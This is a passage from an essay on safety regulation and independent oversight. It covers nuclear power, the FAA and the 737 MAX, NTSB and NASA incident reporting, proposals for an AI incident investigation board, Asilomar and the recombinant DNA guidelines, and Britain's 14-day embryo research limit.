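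A second order the same day directed the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, to authorise a set of privately built test reactors without an NRC licence, aiming to have three running by 4 July 2026. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its safety directives for these reactors and shared them with the companies without publishing them. One agency is again responsible for both promotion and safety approval, at least for test reactors, and the companies again saw documents that the public had not.

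AI is one reason for the haste. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), written for the AI Now Institute, cites a forecast that data centres' demand for power would rise by 160 per cent by 2030. AI companies have talked of needing five to fifty more gigawatts by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor, which closed in 2019, once its owner restarts it.

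Guerra and Khlaaf object that the supposed race to develop AI has become a reason to discard safety standards without a tested replacement. The main standard at issue is the straight-line assumption about radiation, under which every dose does harm in proportion to its size. The executive order said that such models "lack sound scientific basis" and told the NRC to reconsider them. The NRC had reviewed the assumption in 2021 and kept it. As Weinberg's mouse calculation showed, no affordable experiment can settle whether the assumption holds at very low doses, so it matters whom the NRC consults. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* points out that the order has the NRC consult the Departments of Defense and Energy on radiation limits, and that both have reasons to want AI adopted quickly.

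Some of their other arguments are weaker. A reactor's safety does not depend on who buys its electricity, so it is a weak objection that nuclear power for AI exposes the public to radiation without a clear benefit to justify it. They also oppose plans to have language models draft licensing documents. Engineers would still review the drafts, so they go too far in saying that the promised gains in speed are impossible without making licensing ineffective. Their better point is that engineers learn where a plant is weak by working out the safety argument themselves, and may not learn this if they only check a fluent draft.

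They are also right to worry about AI companies that invest in the firms building their reactors. Amazon has invested in X-energy, and Sam Altman of OpenAI chaired another reactor company, Oklo, until April 2025. A customer who is also an owner has two reasons to want an early start-up date, and the new deadlines give the NRC less time to resist.

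## Aviation, private certifiers and independent crash investigators

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether American aircraft are safe to fly, also had a legal duty to promote aviation until 1996. Congress removed that duty after a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 110 people. The double role probably did less damage than the Atomic Energy Commission's, partly because other agencies could look for what the FAA had missed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, and NASA collects confidential reports of near misses.

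### Who learns what

The three agencies handle information differently:

| | FAA certification | NTSB investigation | NASA near-miss reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the evidence | The FAA and the manufacturer, which can keep trade secrets from the public | Investigators and the companies and unions helping them, then the public, apart from cockpit recordings and trade secrets | NASA staff; others see reports without names |
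| Protection for people who speak up | Whistleblower law, which Congress extended to manufacturers' employees in 2020 | Courts cannot admit the board's report in a suit for damages | Confidentiality, and usually no penalty for an accidental violation |
| Force of the findings | Binding: an aircraft without a certificate cannot carry passengers | Recommendations, which the FAA must answer within 90 days | None: NASA sends out alerts and publishes data |

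The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each design, each factory and each finished aircraft. After a crash, an agency that approved the design has a reason to prefer another explanation, such as pilot error. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 to investigate crashes, but put it inside the new Department of Transportation alongside the FAA.

In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed. The crew landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended changes to the door and the floor, but the Federal Aviation Administration let the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, handle the door through voluntary repairs. In March 1974 the same kind of door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. A new law removed the safety board from the Department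 of Transportation in April 1975, on the ground that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies, but the board still could not order repairs.

The board is small, so it asks the manufacturer, the airline and the unions to lend it engineers, but it excludes lawyers and insurers. The engineers see the evidence as it comes in but may not publish it. The research institute RAND warned in 2000 that these helpers have conflicts of interest, since they may later face lawsuits over the same crash. The board's independence also has limits. President Trump dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term ended.

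Near-miss reporting also followed a crash. In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after the pilots and an air traffic controller misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. NASA (2021) recounts that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, which had no way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

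The FAA first tried to collect incident reports itself but had little success, because it could also punish the pilots who sent them. NASA, which could not punish anyone, took over as what *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* calls an "honest broker". Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 with FAA funding. AOPA, a pilots' association, credits the FAA's deputy administrator, James Dow, with insisting on strong immunity despite resistance inside the agency. To be protected, a pilot must file within ten days, and FAA rules bar the agency from asking NASA who sent a report. If the FAA discovers the violation some other way, it can still record it but normally waives the penalty. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

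Reports to the system rose from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year over its first decades, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, and NASA (2017) counted more than 1.3 million in total. These counts don't measure how common a hazard is, because a pilot who has broken a rule has an extra reason to file. SKYbrary, a safety reference site, gives the same warning in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

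Somebody also has to act on the data. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Using data the FAA already had, the NTSB then found more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when a helicopter and an airliner near that airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other.

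### How much safer flying has become, and why

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has tracked the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding. It was one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977, and he and Jan Reig Torra put it at one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell 39-fold, halving about every nine years. In the United States, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), only one passenger died in an airline accident between 2010 and 2018, when there were more than 10 million flights a year.

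Nobody has worked out how much of this is due to regulation, and the causes are hard to separate. Airlines adopted jet engines largely because they were faster and cheaper to run, but they were also more reliable than piston engines. Don Bateman, a company engineer, developed ground-proximity alarms, which warn pilots that they are about to fly into terrain. But the FAA made airlines fit them after the TWA crash, including airlines that might not have paid for them otherwise. Crew training changed in a similar way after 1978, when a United crew ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while busy with a landing-gear problem. The NTSB recommended teaching crews to share information and challenge the captain, United developed a course, and the FAA later made such training compulsory.

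Airlines also have commercial reasons to avoid crashes. When Congress freed them to set their own fares and routes in 1978, it left the safety rules in place, and the accident rate kept falling. But competition can tempt a struggling airline to skimp on safety. In 1990 the economist Nancy Rose found that less profitable airlines, especially smaller ones, tended to have more accidents afterwards.

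International comparisons suggest that better aircraft are only part of the explanation. Barnett and Reig Torra found the risk per boarding more than thirty times higher in the most dangerous group of countries than in the safest, though airlines in both fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models. The safest countries have stricter regulators, but also better airports and more money for training. Regulation probably contributed a large share of the improvement, mainly by making every airline adopt what the best ones had learned.

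### Manufacturers' employees as certifiers

The FAA delegates most certification work. In 2018 employees of four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own companies' aircraft. Private inspectors have helped the government since at least 1927, according to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). The agency's certification work grew fivefold in the half-century before 1993. In 2019 its acting head, Dan Elwell, told Congress that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and 1.8 billion dollars. Money would solve only part of the problem, because the people who best understand a new flight-control system are usually its designers.

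Under the older arrangement, the FAA appointed individual engineers at a manufacturer, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The 2005 programme let the FAA authorise a company instead. An experienced company could choose its own representatives with little FAA involvement, and its managers supervised them. The representatives still had a legal duty to act for the FAA, which could withdraw the company's authority at any time. But Boeing paid its representatives, and its managers controlled much of their contact with the agency.

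Of the 36 people and organisations that commented on the proposal, 14 opposed it, among them United Airlines and unions representing FAA staff. One commenter predicted that checking a company's system instead of its technical decisions would eventually reduce safety. The FAA replied that company approvals were as good as its own and that delegation freed its staff for the most critical work. The manufacturers' trade association, GAMA (2005), called the rule a "win-win situation".

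By 2019 the FAA's Boeing office had only about 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, to oversee some 1,500 Boeing representatives. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

### The 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The engines were larger and sat further forward, which affected the aircraft's handling when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, so one faulty sensor could trigger it.

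Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without training in a simulator, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of a million dollars per aircraft if they needed it. The House committee's staff pieced together how this affected what the company told the FAA:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The staff found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.
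- In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. The minutes warned that calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing engineer representing the FAA agreed to the plan.
- In 2015 another representative asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. Boeing kept the single-sensor design.
- In March 2016 two senior managers approved a change that let MCAS move the tail much further at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the change.

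The Department of Transportation's inspector general compiled a timeline of the certification (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). According to Courthouse News's report on the timeline, FAA personnel involved in test flights had heard about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certification had not. The FAA also delegated more of the work to Boeing over time, from 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016.

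The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out that the crew should use switches to cut the electrical power to the tail's motor, and they landed safely. The captain reported some of the warnings but didn't mention the switches. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft without knowing what the previous crew had learned, just as the TWA crew had not known what the United crew learned before their crash. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

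The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots about the procedure for a runaway tail motor, without naming MCAS. In December its staff estimated that if Boeing never fixed the software, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths. They assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a 30-year life, and that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. Boeing expected to have a fix by July 2019, and the FAA let the MAX keep flying.

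Fifteen crashes over that period is about one per 9,600 aircraft-years (4,800 × 30 ÷ 15). The roughly 400 aircraft in service would fly about 230 aircraft-years in seven months, so on these assumptions the chance of another crash before the fix was about 2 per cent. Officials could have thought this tolerable for a short time.

The estimate's weak point was its assumption about crews. Of the two crews known by then to have faced the fault, one had crashed and the other had needed an extra pilot. If one crew in four would have failed, and the rest of the estimate was right, the chance of another crash before July was about 45 per cent. Rasmussen's study of reactors also depended on guesses about shared failures, but the FAA already had evidence against its guess.

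On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. The cause was again a faulty sensor and MCAS. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, later told House staff that he did not know the details of the December estimate, and the agency would not say which senior officials had seen it.

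### Capture or bad rules?

The House report, which Democratic staff wrote, blamed faulty assumptions and concealment at Boeing and "regulatory capture" at the FAA. FAA managers had overruled the agency's engineers on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the Boeing 787. Two months before the report came out, the committee's leading Republicans had concluded from the inspector general's timeline that the FAA had followed its certification process of the time, but that some assumptions behind its decisions needed to be reexamined, according to Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020).

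These accounts are compatible. In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but found that the process dealt poorly with new technology in old designs and did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. The decisions on rudder cables and lightning fit the idea of capture. Capture explains MCAS less well, because the FAA's specialists mostly lacked information, including a test result they were never sent.

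The problem was misconduct at Boeing as well as a gap in the rules. In January 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud.

The strongest evidence against the 2005 arrangement comes from the representatives inside Boeing who had asked the right questions. Aviation regulators from several countries reviewed the case in 2019 and found that Boeing's procedures made it harder for such people to raise concerns directly with the FAA. A regular FAA contact would have made it easier for a representative to speak up, though nobody can know whether one would have done so.

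### The reform law, the door plug and 2026

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the representatives a manufacturer chooses, and managers who pressure them face fines. Manufacturers must tell the agency about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. The Act also restricts delegating the certification of new safety-critical features. The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, all of which the FAA accepted. Two were still open in mid-2026, including one to update the rule on new technology in existing designs.

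On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 16,000 feet. Everyone on board survived. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. They did not record the work. The reform law had concentrated on how the FAA approves designs, but this was a failure to build an approved design correctly.

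The investigation showed how useful the NTSB's separation from the FAA can be. When a Boeing executive discussed the case with reporters, the board cut off the company's access to the evidence. In June 2025 the board blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and the FAA's failure to make the company fix repeated problems with its records. The board never heard the cockpit recording because the recorder overwrote it after two hours.

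After the accident, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. It had already taken back the final safety check on each new aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that from September 2025 the company and the agency did the check in alternate weeks. Their findings were similar, so in July 2026 the FAA gave the job back to Boeing for both models. By then it had also raised the monthly limit to 47. Alternating weeks was a sensible test, though Boeing knew it was being compared with government inspectors and so had good reason to be careful.

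On 20 October the FAA approved the largest version, the MAX 10. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) described extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights before the approval. Johnsson and Ostrower's *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026) reported that in late November a new assembly line still had to pass an FAA audit before Boeing could deliver aircraft from it.

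### A crash investigator for AI

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed independent oversight of algorithms, modelled partly on the NTSB, and he later called for a National Algorithms Safety Board. Others have started with incident reporting. The AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor helped to set up in 2020, follows aviation's example by recording failures so that developers can avoid repeating them. It relies mostly on news stories, so it misses incidents that companies keep private. In 2024 Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University proposed combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from the public. Some laws now require developers to report serious incidents, but that requirement alone does not establish an independent body to investigate them.

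The United States has tried something similar for software. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which first met in 2022, brought officials and company experts together to study major computer intrusions. It investigated how hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft security key to read American officials' email in 2023. Under the board's questioning, Microsoft corrected its public account of the theft, but neither the company nor the board could establish how the hackers got the key. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and several of its members worked for technology companies. The Trump administration dismissed all the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating another Chinese intrusion.

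Regulators require airliners to carry flight recorders, but a failed AI system may leave no wreckage, only records that its developer can delete. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, 2025) lists what investigators would need to explain a failure by an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own. The list includes logs of what the agent did, documents about how it works, access to the system, and details of the tools it used. Most public incident reports lack this information.

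If a developer has kept the exact model and its inputs, AI investigators can rerun a failure hundreds of times and change one condition at a time, which the NTSB cannot do with a plane crash. A rule requiring developers to keep both for a fixed period after a serious incident would preserve evidence much as a flight recorder does. Rerunning a failure does not always explain it, however, because researchers still understand only part of what happens inside a large model. A safety board would also be of little use for harm that builds up across thousands of small decisions, such as biased refusals of loans, because there may be no single event to investigate.

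Commercial secrecy looks like the easier problem. The NTSB regularly examines manufacturers' confidential designs, and the law limits what it may publish. An AI board could work under the same limits. If some details would help others misuse a model, the board could withhold them until the developer had fixed the weakness.

NASA's reporting system would be harder to copy, because its main incentive would not apply to AI engineers. Pilots report their mistakes partly to avoid losing their licences, and AI engineers have no licence to lose. They are more likely to worry about being fired or sued for revealing company secrets, so they would need protection from their employers more than from the government.

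## Gene splicing and embryo research, where scientists and lay members set limits

Some people thought it wrong to move genes between species or to experiment on human embryos, however careful the laboratory, whereas hardly anyone objected to airliners on principle. In the 1970s American biologists treated gene splicing as a safety problem and largely wrote the first rules themselves. In the 1980s British politicians instead took advice on embryo research from a mixed committee chaired by a philosopher. They then fixed the main limits in law and left individual decisions to an authority with a majority of lay members, who come from outside the professions it oversees.

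### The 1974 letter

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA with enzymes and join pieces from different organisms. They usually put this recombinant DNA into the bacterium *E. coli* to multiply it. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so a gene added in the laboratory might spread.

Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published the following July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.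 The eleven signers admitted that they were judging potential risks with little data, and that the pause might end some worthwhile research. Two of them, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed the technique.

The letter had no legal force, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Compliance was easier because few laboratories could do the work, the pause covered only two types of experiment, and the signers had asked for an international meeting within months to decide what to do next.

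### Asilomar

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk and that would be strictest at the start. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment:

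| Level | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth; restricted access; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting random pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves; low air pressure to keep germs in; bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
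| High | Making organisms that could severely harm people or the environment | Airlocks, showers and filtered or incinerated exhaust air; rigorously tested bacteria that cannot spread |

They wanted researchers to put off some experiments, including splicing DNA from the most dangerous microbes, splicing toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The most original idea was biological containment, which meant using bacteria that would die outside the laboratory and so do much less harm if they escaped. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama spent more than a year building such a strain, which needed nutrients it could not find in the human gut.

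The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, as David Baltimore, one of the letter's signers, told the meeting at the start. At the time, the Soviet Union was secretly starting a programme to use the new techniques in weapons. In a session on the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that their laboratories could be liable if someone fell ill.

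### Guidelines enforced through grants

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the statement into detailed guidelines and released them on 23 June 1976. The NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* acknowledged that its rules were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The rules numbered the levels of physical containment from P1 to P4 and ranked the weakened bacteria separately, so a researcher with a safer strain could sometimes use a less elaborate laboratory.

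At first the guidelines bound only NIH-supported research, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Other federal agencies then agreed to hold the scientists they funded to the same rules. A scientist who broke them could lose a grant, a serious threat to an academic laboratory. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without his university's approval, and he lost part of his federal funding.

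Donald Fredrickson, the director of the NIH, preferred guidelines to a law because he could revise them quickly. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency paying for most of the research should not also police it. The Atomic Energy Commission had just lost its double role of promoting and regulating nuclear power for a similar reason. Fredrickson issued the guidelines before finishing an environmental impact statement because he thought it most urgent to let the research go on, which lends some support to Chargaff's objection.

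The threat of losing a grant could not deter companies that had no grants. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* recounts that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their existing powers to make the few private laboratories comply. Those powers must have had gaps, because in March 1977 a committee of the agencies agreed that new legislation was necessary. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, but none passed. Some members wanted strong penalties, others trusted the scientists, and others wanted to leave the matter to local governments. Most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

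### The Cambridge board

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already acted. In the summer of 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory there, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to stop it. After two stormy hearings, the city council banned the research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for three months and asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

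Some people advised Sullivan to mix supporters and opponents of the research with a few neutral citizens. He rejected this, explaining in a letter to the council that it would tend to set the members against each other (City of Cambridge, 1976). Instead he chose lay residents, none of whom had done biological research. The Harvard Crimson first reported nine names, while Cambridge Day counts seven members who did the work. They included a physician, a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a scholar of urban development, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University.

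The board met twice a week for four months and ran itself much like a jury. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Vellucci tried once more for a complete ban. When that failed, he joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's proposals, Dalton's *CERB Proposals Become Law* reported that February.

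According to the National Library of Medicine, the city's rules made safety training compulsory and put laboratory technicians on the committees that oversaw the research. Technicians were most likely to breathe in or spill the bacteria, but the NIH guidelines had not given them a place on these committees. A city ordinance could also bind a company as easily as a university, which the grant system could not do.

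George Wald, a Harvard Nobel laureate who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported it, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them. Lippmann had doubted that outsiders could judge the merits of a technical question, but the board did so well enough to satisfy experts on both sides. Its members had far more time than a voter has, however. They also settled on rules close to the experts' own, so it is hard to know how far they judged for themselves. Cambridge Day notes that the scientists who wanted the research made the more polished case.

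The council had asked the board only whether the work might harm residents. The board's members kept to that question, although they wrote that the social and ethical side of genetic research needed a much wider debate.

### Why the NIH relaxed the rules

In January 1979 the NIH eased its requirements for most work with *E. coli*, after years in which no such experiment had done harm. The absence of harm was weak evidence of safety on its own, like the Atomic Energy Commission's 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe.

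Direct tests were more convincing. A 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not become an epidemic germ, because it had lost too many of the traits needed to live in the gut and spread. NIH scientists then tried one of the experiments that had worried people in 1974, putting the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and feeding the bacteria to mice. The virus normally infects mice very easily, but these mice did not catch it. Some forms of the spliced DNA could still infect mice when injected, though far less readily than the virus itself.

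The historian Susan Wright later argued that the Falmouth workshop had mostly considered epidemics, and that officials stretched its reassuring conclusions to cover smaller dangers, such as illness among laboratory staff. Competition from foreign laboratories also put pressure on the NIH to relax its rules. Still, the later record supports the decision. According to the National Library of Medicine, three decades of this research produced no new epidemic germ by accident.

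In 1978 Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, also had the NIH's own advisory committee expanded to include lay members, with a former congressman, Ray Thornton, as chair. Fredrickson doubted that the lay members could follow the science, but he later supported the change because it had calmed the politics.

### Was Asilomar a good model?

Asilomar's defenders have a strong case on safety. The scientists warned of the risks before anyone was hurt, accepted delays to their own work, and began with strict rules that they could loosen as they learned more. The lead industry, whose product was already on sale, had done the reverse.

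The critics are mostly concerned with who chose the questions. Krimsky, the Cambridge board member, argued in his history of the controversy, *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), that the organisers had narrowed the debate to laboratory hazards, which only biologists seemed qualified to judge. In 2015 Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha made a similar case against using Asilomar as the model for gene editing. They pointed out that participants had not considered the effects of companies releasing engineered organisms on farms, which later caused a bitter dispute. Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (2025) describes Asilomar's lasting legacy as an approach to scientific self-regulation rather than any specific rule.

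Nobody disputes that the containment worked, so the safety record is no defence against this criticism. But 150 biologists could hardly have settled the ethics of altering human beings in four days, and leaving the question alone may have been more legitimate than trying. The worse failure was that nobody else took it up until 1980, when a presidential commission began to study it after Protestant, Catholic and Jewish leaders complained to President Carter.

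In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. *Fifty years after ‘Asilomar,’ scientists meet again to debate biotech’s modern-day threats* (Cohen, 2025) describes how the event began on the beach with a mock burial of the original meeting. Participants discussed topics including mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Connecticut Public (2025) that the field had been small enough in 1975 to keep "under control", but that the tools were now cheap and widespread. He had come to think that researchers should not be the only ones with a say.

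The organisers had invited many younger and more varied participants, but Kosmehl (2025), in *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"*, an account by a campaigner who attended on a grant, still called the event exclusive and summed up its spirit as "Move fast, don't ask questions". Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) found continuities between the two meetings, especially in how the scientists related to the watching public. Inf'OGM (2025) pointed out that the 300 participants failed to produce a joint statement. The first meeting had reached agreement partly because most of its members did the same kind of work and the agenda was narrow.

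### The Warnock Committee

In 1978 a British woman gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The technique left spare embryos that scientists could study, and almost no British law covered them. In 1982 the government appointed a sixteen-member committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. It included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and Anne McLaren, an expert on the development of mammals.

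In its 1984 report, the committee declined to decide when an embryo becomes a person, reasoning that any answer would mix fact with moral judgement. It asked instead how people ought to treat an embryo. Unlike Weinberg's trans-scientific questions, which were questions of fact, this was a moral question that no amount of embryo research could have answered.

A majority recommended allowing research for up to 14 days after fertilisation. At about that time the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks where the body's axis will form. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* explains that the embryo can also no longer split into twins after this point. Before then, it is hard to call it a single individual. The majority could have chosen a different biological limit, such as implantation in the womb, which happens about a week earlier. A limit based mainly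 on pain could have allowed many more weeks.

Warnock defended the 14-day limit partly on practical grounds. Although it was not a number she "drew out of a hat", she wanted one that an inspector could enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14".

Three members of the committee wanted to ban all research on embryos, and four others wanted to ban creating embryos for research. They published their dissents with the report, so Parliament could see how closely the committee had divided.

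### Parliament's limits and the authority's cases

Parliament nearly rejected the compromise. In 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for the principle of a private member's bill that would have banned embryo research, and its opponents stopped it only by using up the time available for debate. Scientists and families affected by inherited disease then campaigned for research. In 1990 the government put two versions of the key clause before Parliament, one banning research and the other allowing it on embryos up to 14 days old. MPs voted without party instructions and chose to allow research by 364 to 193.

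The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 forbids keeping or using an embryo after the primitive streak appears, and treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days, not counting time spent frozen. Breaking this limit is punishable by up to ten years in prison. Research on embryos requires a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which the Act created.

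The Act also restricts who may run the authority. The chair and deputy chair must never have been doctors, worked with embryos, or directly commissioned or funded research on them. Of the other members, at least a third but fewer than half must come from these groups. If there are twelve other members, for example, four or five must be experts, so at least nine of the full fourteen are lay. The authority therefore always includes experts, but they cannot outvote the lay members.

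Parliament kept the basic choices for itself by listing in law the purposes that embryo research may serve. The authority can license a project only if it is satisfied that the project serves one of these purposes and needs to use embryos. It also sets conditions and inspects the laboratories. When scientists wanted to study embryonic stem cells for treating serious diseases, ministers had to ask Parliament to add new purposes, which it did in 2001. In 2016, however, the authority could license Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute to edit genes in embryos for research, because the work fitted purposes that Parliament had already approved.

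The boundary between Parliament's decisions and the authority's was not always clear. In 2001 the authority agreed in principle to let parents choose an embryo whose tissue would match that of a sick child. Opponents argued that Parliament had never approved this, but the country's highest court ruled in 2005 that the Act left the question to the authority.

### Compromise on a moral question

People who believe that a human life deserves full protection from fertilisation onwards find a 14-day limit on embryo research no more acceptable than a 40-day one. The Christian Institute's *CI* (December 2026) takes this position and calls the latest attempt to extend the limit a "moral outrage". The philosopher R. M. Hare, who criticised the Warnock Committee from the other side, thought it had relied too much on public feeling and given too little argument for its conclusions.

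The committee's task was to recommend a law for people who disagree. Both criticisms would be fair if it had instead taken on the more ambitious job of finding the moral truth. A majority vote does not make the limit right, but the losing side could publish its reasons and try to persuade the next Parliament. Opponents of human genetic engineering had no such opportunity at Asilomar.

Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, doubts that the limit was ever a moral constraint. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* (December 2026), she notes that scientists in 1990 could keep embryos alive for only a few days, so the rule hardly restricted their research, and they started asking for an extension once it did.

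She is right about the timing, but the limit has since held when researchers might have gone past it. Two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days in 2016 and stopped because of the limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics noted in a June 2026 briefing that researchers in Britain now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, not because their methods fail.

### From 14 days to 28 or 30

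The HFEA recommended in 2024 that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days, as BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reported. Its lay majority had evidently not made it hostile to research. Scientists know little about the third and fourth weeks of development, when the heart starts to form and the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes. They can study later stages through tissue donated after miscarriages and abortions.

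In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent body, went slightly further and proposed a maximum of 30 days, to give researchers a better chance of seeing the neural tube finish closing. Each project that went beyond 14 days would have to justify its own limit, which the HFEA would write into the licence.

The Nuffield Council's working group had consulted 110 members of the public, among others. *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, says the group considered options ranging from banning embryo research to dropping the legal limit and leaving every case to the regulator. The group also considered a limit of 56 days, when most major organs have formed, but found less public support for it. Robin Lovell-Badge, a stem-cell biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, said that at 30 days an embryo is still a long way from being able to feel pain.

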